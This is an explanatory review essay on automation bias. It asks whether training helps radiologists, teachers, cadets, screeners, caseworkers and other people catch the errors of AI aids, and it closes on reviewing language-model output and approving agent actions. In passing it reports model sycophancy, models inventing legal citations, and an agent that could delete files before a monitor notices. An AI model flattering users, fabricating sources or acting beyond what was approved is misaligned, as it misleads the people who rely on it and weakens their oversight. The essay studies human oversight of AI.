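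Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with a commercial AI program and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the program marked something harmless as an aneurysm. The three least experienced radiologists rated 63% of these places as certainly normal when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the false mark. The three most experienced radiologists rated 63% as certainly normal both with and without the program.

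Experience therefore seemed to protect fully against the false marks, but only partly against the wrong mammogram ratings. This may be because an expert can inspect the place a mark points to, but has to check a suggested rating against the whole image. The difference could also be due to chance, since each of Kim's groups had only three readers, who together made 30 ratings of the false marks.

The program still helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the program. But they also raised more false alarms with it, recommending a follow-up MRI for 21 of the false marks, compared with nine when working alone. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so some of these recommendations could have been made to avoid blame.

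Both experiments dealt with errors of commission. Sánchez describes an experiment on errors of omission, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small and contained an unusually large number of AI errors. But the readers were working professionals who examined the same cases under both conditions, so the result is direct evidence that when an AI fails to flag a cancer, experts can miss one they would otherwise find.

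*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports an experiment on diagnosing ear infections. Medical students, followed by the least experienced physicians, were the most likely both to follow wrong advice and to stick with a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. The most experienced physicians were the most accurate with the AI's help. This is what one would expect if experience improves people's ability to tell good advice from bad, rather than simply making them trust the AI less.

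Lower reliance on an aid is weaker evidence of good judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the 28 pathology experts mentioned earlier estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. More experienced participants moved less towards the AI's figure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it), the study's statistical model predicts a difference of about 0.18 between people with under five years of experience and those with over 15. But the AI improved the group's estimates on average, so those who moved less may have avoided some bad advice and also missed some of the benefit.

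The 38 harmful switches described earlier, in which an estimate moved from the correct side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side, made up 7% of the assisted estimates. The AI was right in many of the other cases, so the rate must be higher among cases where such an error was possible. But estimates made by eye vary from day to day, and nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 might have changed anyway.

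Experience gained over years with an aid may also differ from experience gained without one. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study covered only the three months before and the three months after, and had no comparison group, so a change in patients could explain the drop. If the endoscopists' skill did decline, employers can't assume that expert reviewers will remain able to catch a system's mistakes.

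### Teachers reviewing an AI's marks

Teachers correct mistakes for a living, so they are a good test of whether a professional habit of checking carries over to AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece, who averaged about 20 years of experience. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which the fair mark was 8, while others saw one with a single correct answer, for which it was 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI grader, then asked what mark the work deserved.

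When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had made the suggestion, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made this gap 22% larger, a difference of 0.30 points, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

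Teachers therefore corrected less of a harsh error when they attributed it to an AI. Parker (2026) wrongly claims in *Humans Monitoring AI*, a news article about the experiment, that teachers intervened more against a harsh AI.

When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no significant difference. But plausible effects range from 0.63 points closer to the fair mark to 0.41 points further away, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

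The AI label explains only a small part of the teachers' errors. When the harsh mark came from a colleague, they still left nearly half of the three-point error in place, although the list made the fair mark easy to work out. Some may have had their own views about how to mark the exercise. Others probably deferred to the number they were given, whoever it came from. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

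Goulas and colleagues found a significant effect of the AI label on harsh marks among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who considered themselves good with technology. They found no significant effect among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers or those less confident with technology. An effect that is significant in one group and not in another doesn't show that the groups differ, so these results don't mean that confidence with technology makes people careless. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the estimated ranges overlap for some groups, including the age groups. The effect did not vary significantly with years of teaching.

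These results give employers no reason to excuse staff who are comfortable with computers from training. They are also further evidence that general opinions of AI are a poor guide to behaviour. On average, the teachers were somewhat unwilling to let an AI grade students' work, yet they accepted more unfairness from it than from a colleague.

It is not clear why they did so. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence in the AI. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they could also have been partly justifying their choice.

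### West Point cadets and the public

The United States Military Academy at West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about making decisions in combat. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger and with some university education. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

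In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right and this error was impossible. Kahn and colleagues estimate that the rates in trials with wrong advice were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for several differences between the groups.

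The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. People who are guessing have a good reason to take advice, so the public's readiness to switch may have been sensible. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference between the groups after adjusting for practice scores, but each person's score came from only five trials, so it is a rough measure of skill.

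Even if the cadets' advantage did not come from their eyesight or effort on the day, this comparison cannot establish whether West Point produced it. The academy selects its students, and they choose a career in which recognising aircraft could matter. The cadets were more often male and more often studied science or engineering. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, when AI tools were far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause. Researchers could investigate this by testing cadets when they arrive and again after a course on AI, with some randomly assigned to take the course later.

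Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. Since the advice was correct in about half of the trials, this would mean that people rejected correct advice nine times out of ten. The count probably includes trials in which a person's first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change. We therefore can't tell from this figure whether the cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept help when they needed it.

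One result does suggest that cadets paid more attention than the public did to what they were told about the adviser. Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was described as still under way. The public switched about equally often in both cases. The researchers varied the correctness of the advice at random, so heeding the description couldn't improve accuracy here, but doing so could help where testing does make a system more reliable.

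### Drivers who knew the car's limits

A partly automated car steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, so an ordinary driver becomes a supervisor who has to step in when the car can't handle a situation. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Trent Victor and colleagues, describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After about 30 minutes of nearly faultless automated driving, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag on the road.

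Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also explicitly told the drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Similarly, the Berlin students opened the right readings and still accepted a false diagnosis. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to handle it.

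The crash rate shows that instruction did not prevent the error, but not how many more drivers would have crashed without instruction. In a simulator study, *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (2022), Chelsea DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez compared two ways of instructing drivers about advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). One taught the situations in which the systems fail, and the other stressed that the driver remains responsible. They concluded that drivers can do without a complete list of limitations.

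This seems to conflict with the hiring experiment, in which people who read that they were responsible checked no more than the control group. The different tasks may explain this. A driver who feels responsible knows to watch the road and be ready to brake, but someone reviewing a job applicant has to choose which of many pages to check, and feeling responsible doesn't help with that choice. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the drivers were not professionals.

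### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports can keep training security screeners while they work. A program called threat image projection occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was fictional or, if they let the bag through, that they missed it, and the program records the result. A miss harms nobody because the pictured weapon isn't in the bag.

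The method addresses a problem that screeners share with people who review reliable software. Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, and people get worse at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. Wolfe's group later found that newly trained airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

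In further experiments, published in 2007, the same group gave people short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. People then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again, mainly because they were more willing to report one. Projected threats could work the same way, since they make threats more common and give feedback on each. But the experiments were done in a laboratory and did not test projection at a checkpoint.

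The best-known checkpoint studies use projected threat images to measure the effect of other training. In *Adaptive computer-based training increases on the job performance of X-ray screeners* (2007), Adrian Schwaninger, Franziska Hofer and Olive Wetter report that screeners who practised with a computer program detected more projected threats at work, including items that had not appeared in the program. This shows that skill from a course can carry over to the job, but not how much the projected images themselves teach.

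Testing individual screeners this way takes many images. Suppose a screener would catch 80% of projected threats in the long run. After 50 threats, the measured rate could easily be from 69% to 91%. Narrowing that range to four percentage points either side of 80% takes about 400 threats. If one bag in 100 has a projected threat, the screener has to view 40,000 bags to see that many. Managers also need the screener's false rejection rate, which here is the share of harmless bags the screener stops.

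A benefits office could copy the method by planting wrong recommendations among real cases, as long as it removed them before they affected anyone. The reviewers' task would differ from that of a screener who searches each image without advice. The planted recommendations would have to look like the software's real mistakes, or reviewers might learn to recognise only the planted ones.

### Patriot and Aegis crews

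The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that can detect, identify and fire at targets with little human help, but the two services have trained their crews differently. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the system for decades, criticised the training for relying on routine drills instead of developing expert judgement.

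On Aegis ships, the captain approves the rules for what the system may do by itself, and the crew can choose how much automation to use for different threats. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, contrasts this emphasis on human control with the Army's greater trust in automation. The contrast suggests that crews may learn how far to trust a system from the way their organisation uses it, and that a lesson on automation bias might do little for a crew whose drills reward quick agreement with the system.

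But the two services also differ in many ways besides training. In 2003, Patriot crews expected ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to decide, and they worked in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Nobody has counted how often each service's crews correctly overruled their system, so the comparison relies on a few disasters instead of error rates.

The Navy has also shot down aircraft by mistake. A culture of human control may reduce overreliance on automation, but crews can still make other fatal mistakes. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and sending a civilian signal, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Kahn and colleagues cite this in their paper on West Point as a crew rejecting correct information from a machine. In December 2024, another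 Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived.

### Public officials, face-recognition reviewers and caseworkers

Oversight laws are often aimed at officials who decide on benefits, policing or child protection. Researchers have studied how these officials use automated advice, but no published evaluation appears to have measured how many of a system's errors they caught before and after training.

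In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied 1,345 Dutch civil servants, a group close to the professionals this section covers. They found no greater tendency to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. They ran this experiment shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. The scandal may have made officials warier of algorithms, but two earlier experiments with members of the public gave the same result. The officials may still have relied too much on both the algorithm and the human expert.

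A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a more natural test. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and for a time the software showed some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Staff could see other information about the family and seem to have used it. The study shows that they can resist bad advice in real decisions, but not whether training taught them to.

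The evidence on face recognition comes closest to an evaluation of training. David White and colleagues (*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, 2015) gave people lists of possible matches that software had picked from a passport database. Participants had to decide which face, if any, belonged to the person they were looking for. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, and both groups made errors about half the time. Specialist facial examiners, who had far more training, did better by 20 percentage points.

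As in the West Point comparison, selection may explain that advantage, since an agency may choose examiners who already have a talent for faces. Alice Towler and colleagues avoided this problem by testing people before and after professional courses (*Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, 2019). Courses of an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, and a three-day course brought modest and inconsistent gains. Nearly all trainees thought they had improved. However, these courses taught people to compare faces, and the tests did not include wrong suggestions from software.

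An agency that plants errors could fill this gap with a fairly small study. To detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of errors caught, it would need about 100 judgements of planted errors from trained reviewers and 100 from reviewers still waiting for the course. It would need somewhat more if each reviewer judged several errors, because one person's judgements tend to be alike. Twenty-five reviewers in each group, each judging five or six planted errors, might be enough.

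## Can people be trained to check the output of language models and AI agents?

An agency can plant a wrong recommendation among real cases because it knows what the right one is. Errors are harder to define when the output is text. Suppose a caseworker asks a language model such as ChatGPT to summarise a 40-page case file. The summary may be mostly accurate but misstate one date and leave out a hospital admission.

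### What is different about generated text

Students in Skitka's simulator could catch a wrong directive by looking at a gauge on the same screen. The caseworker can check the summary only against the file, and she can't tell from the summary which sentence to look up first.

According to Ibrahim and colleagues, errors in language models' output are hard to notice because invented content appears in the same fluent, confident style as facts, the text has the citations and orderly structure of expert writing, and the models can't reliably indicate uncertainty. Readers may then take good writing as a sign of accuracy. In one American court case, lawyers submitted a brief that cited six decisions a language model had made up. A citation used to be fairly good evidence that a case existed, because a person usually had to find the case to cite it.

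Models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. If the caseworker asks why a family's income fell in March, the model may explain a fall that never happened. She is unlikely to suspect the error because it began in her own question.

Fluent text may cause more automation bias than a score or an alarm does, but this hasn't been established. Sánchez considers it plausible, though he notes that the studies in his review did not test it directly. People do seem to spot some errors more easily than others. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from a chatbot, participants largely agreed with one another about accurate answers. Some inaccurate answers met with strong scepticism, while others drew notable agreement. The result of a trial that tests people on three or four errors may therefore depend as much on which errors it uses as on the training.

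Partly correct answers also make the detection rate harder to interpret. If a summary contains 39 true claims and one false one, a reviewer who rejects the whole summary has caught the error but also rejected 39 true claims. It makes more sense to score reviewers on each claim than on each summary, but few experiments do.

### A procedure for checking text

A course could teach the caseworker to split a summary into separate claims, rank them by how much harm an error would do, check the highest-ranked ones against a source other than the model, and redo a small part of the work herself.

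Splitting the text into claims keeps a reviewer from missing a bad sentence because the whole seems good. Ranking the claims matters because random checks are poor at finding a single error. If one of 40 claims is wrong and she checks ten at random, she has a 25% chance of finding it. If four are wrong, she has about a 70% chance of finding at least one. A random sample can therefore help her spot a sloppy summary, but she also has to check every claim her decision depends on.

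Reviewers need to check a model's output against an independent source because the model's explanation of a wrong answer can be convincing. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023), Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 80 crowd workers to check factual claims. Workers who read a language model's explanation were faster than those who read search results, and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong. Workers who read both did no better than those who read only the search results.

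Redoing part of the work is the only step likely to reveal what the summary left out. The hospital admission won't appear on a list of the summary's claims, but the caseworker could find it by reading a few pages of the file and noting what seems important. A later section discusses whether she should do this before or after reading the summary.

Some evidence suggests that people can learn to check a text against outside sources. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Sam Wineburg and colleagues (2022) taught some of the 499 American high school students in their study to leave an unfamiliar website and find out what others say about it, as professional fact-checkers do. After six 50-minute lessons, these students had improved more at judging online sources than those who had ordinary classes. However, the study concerned websites, which have owners whose reputations students can look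 up, while a language model's answer often has no identifiable source. The trials with language models described below tested parts of the four-step procedure, but none tested all of it.

### Consultants who had an overview of GPT-4

An early experiment suggested that a short introduction to a language model could make people worse at spotting its mistakes. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2023) randomly assigned 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to write prompts for it.

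Some of the consultants worked on tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing a new product, and did better with it. Others had to analyse a business case that the researchers had designed so that the model would fail. To solve it, they had to combine figures in a spreadsheet with comments from interviews.

Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 84.5% of consultants without AI got the business case right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI. MIT Sloan reports a drop of 13 percentage points with GPT-4 alone and 24 points with GPT-4 and the overview, so the consultants who had the overview were the group that scored 60.0%.

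The harm from using GPT-4 on this case is well established, but the additional harm from the overview is not. If the researchers divided the consultants evenly across the two kinds of task and the three conditions, each group had about 126 people. With groups of that size, a 10.6-point gap has a p-value of about 0.08, so chance could explain it.

If the gap is real, the content of the overview may be the reason. It taught people to get more out of GPT-4, which could easily have raised their confidence in the model. Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people with AI would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". According to the Boston Consulting Group's own account, even participants warned about possible wrong answers did not challenge them.

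The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 was new in 2023 and a current model might solve the case it got wrong. But teaching people to use a tool well is still different from teaching them to check it, and many AI literacy courses mostly teach people to use the tool.

### Warnings and short texts

Later experiments tested lessons about the limits of language models. The evidence is mixed on the shortest kind of lesson, a one-line warning beside the model's answer.

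In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Mahjabin Nahar and colleagues asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of answers that were genuine, slightly false or badly false. A warning about possible inaccuracies made people better at detecting the false answers without significantly reducing their belief in the genuine ones. But asking people to rate accuracy directs their attention to errors from the start, whereas people who use a chatbot at work are usually trying to get something else done.

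In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Jessica Bo and colleagues had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities in images. Participants then saw a language model's advice and could change their answers. The researchers tested three interventions, including a disclaimer telling people to verify the advice. They concluded that the interventions reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice.

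In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of high school to read either a brief description of ChatGPT or the same description followed by an explanation of how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The longer text included screenshots of ChatGPT's mistakes and took an average of 4.3 minutes to read.

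The 36 students in the analysis then worked through eight math puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, and half of the answers were wrong. Students chose whether to use the answer, and if they refused it, they could choose one of the remaining options themselves.

| Measure | Brief description (17 students) | Lesson on limits and use (19 students) |
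|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Right decisions about whether to use the answer | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The last row is an average calculated from the other two. Students given the lesson rejected correct answers nearly twice as often, a statistically significant difference. They also accepted fewer wrong answers, but that difference was not significant. With so few students, the lesson's true effect on accepting wrong answers could be anywhere from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 13. Puppart and Aru also excluded five people who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds, so the remaining students in the lesson group may have been more diligent than those in the other group.

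Students who read the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. The lesson may therefore have failed to teach what matters most for catching errors. It made students more willing to reject answers but gave them no method for deciding which ones to reject.

Students who rejected a wrong answer usually did not find the right one. When the model was wrong, students across both groups accepted its answer 52% of the time, rejected it but chose another wrong answer 33% of the time, and solved the puzzle 15% of the time. The lesson did not teach mathematics, and a student who can't solve a puzzle has little to check the model's answer against. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones.

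Puppart and Aru contrast their result with two earlier experiments on other kinds of AI. In one, reading a short warning that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced people's overreliance. In the other, by Morrill and Noetel, reading a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and under-reliance. The warning may have worked because people learned from it which cases to doubt.

### Lessons with practice

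People may need to practise judging answers before a lesson helps them. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with students aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. After an explanation of how language models work and fail, the students discussed faulty answers together. In small groups, they then took a goal and a draft prompt and predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer. They tried the prompt, judged the result, and either revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

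Two days later, the students solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The researchers had secretly left important information out of half of the prompts, so that the chatbot was likely to give a vague or incomplete answer.

The analysis compared 76 students who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not. The trained students accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the untrained students. When they accepted one, the trained students asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the untrained students. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, which suggests that they were better at telling good answers from bad.

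This is the most encouraging result among these trials, because the students changed what they did and applied a habit to problems they had not practised. They accepted complete prompts almost as often as the others (74.4% against 79.2%), so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. Their final scores were modestly higher (11.4 out of 20 against 10.3).

The evidence has several weaknesses. The school assigned whole classes to groups according to the timetable, so differences between classes or their teachers could explain some of the gap. Clerc and colleagues treated students from the same class as independent, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. The trained group also did not score significantly higher on telling complete prompts from incomplete ones (d' of 0.53, against 0.28 for the other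 group).

The students also asked the chatbot follow-up questions instead of looking anything up. A follow-up question works well when an answer is vague because the prompt was vague, but much less well when the answer is wrong but sounds confident, since the second answer comes from the same source as the first. Clerc and colleagues acknowledge that their workshop did not cover checking facts against external sources or recognising sycophancy.

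Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tried to train people to deal with sycophancy. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness for survival in an imagined emergency, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final ranking. They did this for two scenarios before training and two after. The researchers compared the rankings with those of experts.

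The quality of the model's advice depended on what people told it. Those who started with a poor ranking received poorer advice, and their final rankings were worse when the model repeated more of their mistakes. Reviewers who include their own opinion in the question may mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation.

All participants watched a video that introduced AI literacy and the problem of sycophancy. About half then learned general rules for writing clear prompts. The rest learned to leave their own assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence. In this second group, the model was less likely to rank a person's mistaken choice in the same position as the person had, but it was no less likely to include that choice somewhere in the ranking. The second group's final rankings did not improve more than the first group's.

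Even the reduction in copying may partly be chance. On one measure, the model initially agreed more with users' mistaken choices in the group given a detailed lesson on sycophancy, and unusually high values tend to fall on their own. The experiment also doesn't show that training is useless, because the other group got a brief lesson on sycophancy rather than none.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

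A few minutes or hours of training may be too little. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, sets a minimum of ten hours of training, including practice in evaluating what a model writes.

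Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical resources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The errors were subtle but clinically important, and the researchers meant them to be detectable by a trained doctor. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

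Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. They looked at the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
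| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The effect of a wrong recommendation must have been larger than the averages in the table show, because they cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw the same advice. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with unaltered advice, the physicians who saw errors gave the correct first-choice diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice, a drop of nearly 29 percentage points.

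Wrong advice lowered the scores of physicians in this trial even though they had all taken a 20-hour course on language models and how to evaluate them. The trial cannot show how much the course helped, if at all, because it had no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have done much worse with the same wrong advice, or just as badly.

The gap between the groups also overstates automation bias. Physicians with unaltered advice had correct advice on all six cases, while the others had it on only three. A physician who spotted all three errors would still have had to diagnose those cases without help, and would probably have scored lower than a colleague with correct advice. Only a group with no AI could show how much of the drop came from being misled.

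Reviewers who disregard a language model's advice could lose considerable help. In another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians worked on up to six cases. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The trained physicians therefore left some of its correct advice unused, which can reduce accuracy just as following wrong advice can.

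*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, tested whether information shown at the moment of decision could add to the effect of training. In the trial, 72 trained physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a coloured rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, so training had evidently left room for improvement. However, the trial again had no untrained group, and it can't separate the effect of showing the model's general accuracy from the effect of the ratings.

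Results were similarly mixed for medical students. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then asked them to rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. After using it, 65 students ranked the diagnoses more accurately and 26 less accurately. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they knew it had affected them but apparently not whether it had helped. The study had no comparison group that didn't receive the lecture, so it doesn't show whether the lecture reduced the number who got worse.

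In the trials with physicians, half the advice was wrong for those who were shown errors, and the same was true for the Estonian students. Serious errors would usually be rarer at work, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that people would then miss a larger share of them.

### AI literacy and overconfidence

People who know more about AI may also overestimate how well they use it. *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*, by Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues, found that people of every skill level overestimated their performance when they used ChatGPT, and that those with more AI literacy did so the most (Neuroscience News, *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*). In the main experiment, 246 people used ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the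 test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

This is a correlation, so it does not show that a course in AI makes people overconfident. Participants rated their own AI knowledge in a questionnaire, and someone who tends to rate himself generously would claim both high AI literacy and a high test score, even if the two were unrelated. Participants also estimated how many answers they had got right, which is different from noticing a particular wrong answer.

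Other correlations point the opposite way. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Maia Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments with advice from a machine-learning system. Clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose the recommended treatment than those who were extremely familiar with it. But the two groups may also have differed in age, training or medical skill, and choosing the recommended treatment is a mistake only if the recommendation is wrong.

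The evidence is stronger that questionnaires are a poor way to judge a course. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who took a role-playing lesson on how a language model learns reported higher AI literacy than a control group, averaging 55.2 against 51.4. Such a gain is easy to produce and may mean little. Among Clerc's students, self-reported trust in AI and understanding of it had essentially no correlation (0.01) with scores on the science problems. An employer who wants to know whether staff can check a model's output needs to test them on that task.

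Confidence still matters because people who feel sure have little reason to look further. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately chose a model that was usually wrong on their questions. People who worked without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly and admitted that they didn't know 44% of the time. With the AI, they got 9% right and admitted ignorance only 3% of the time. Paying people for good performance raised these figures to 16% and 8%. Motivation helped a little, but paid people with the AI still did worse than unpaid people without it.

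### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Some agents ask permission before each risky step. The reviewer then has to judge what the step will do and whether it is within the task, usually while a half-finished job is on hold.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell whether users were approving requests without checking them. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and a user refuses 70, his approval rate is 93% whether he refused all ten harmful requests or none of them.

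Habits also change as people gain experience. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one round of work between messages from the user.)

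Anthropic interprets this as a change in method, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, since someone who no longer approves each step has more need to interrupt. But it could also be that people who found the agent unreliable gave up long before their 750th session, leaving a group who trusted it from the start. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which go wrong more often. The data come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and they include the number of interruptions but not how many harmful actions users stopped or missed.

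Interrupting an agent also requires someone to be watching it. A person who approves each command sees it before it runs, but a person who monitors a long job may not notice that a folder is being deleted until it is gone. This resembles the difference in Skitka's experiment between checking a directive on the screen and noticing an event that the aid did not report.

A user study suggests that people who review an agent's plan in advance can easily place too much trust in it if it looks plausible. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people supervise agents doing everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. People could help plan the work, help carry it out, or do both, and their involvement could correct some mistakes. The researchers varied how much people were involved, but did not train anyone to spot a bad plan.

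### Reviewing code written by AI

Code can be easier to check than prose because a programmer can run and test it. But code can pass every test and still contain a security flaw that nobody thought to test for.

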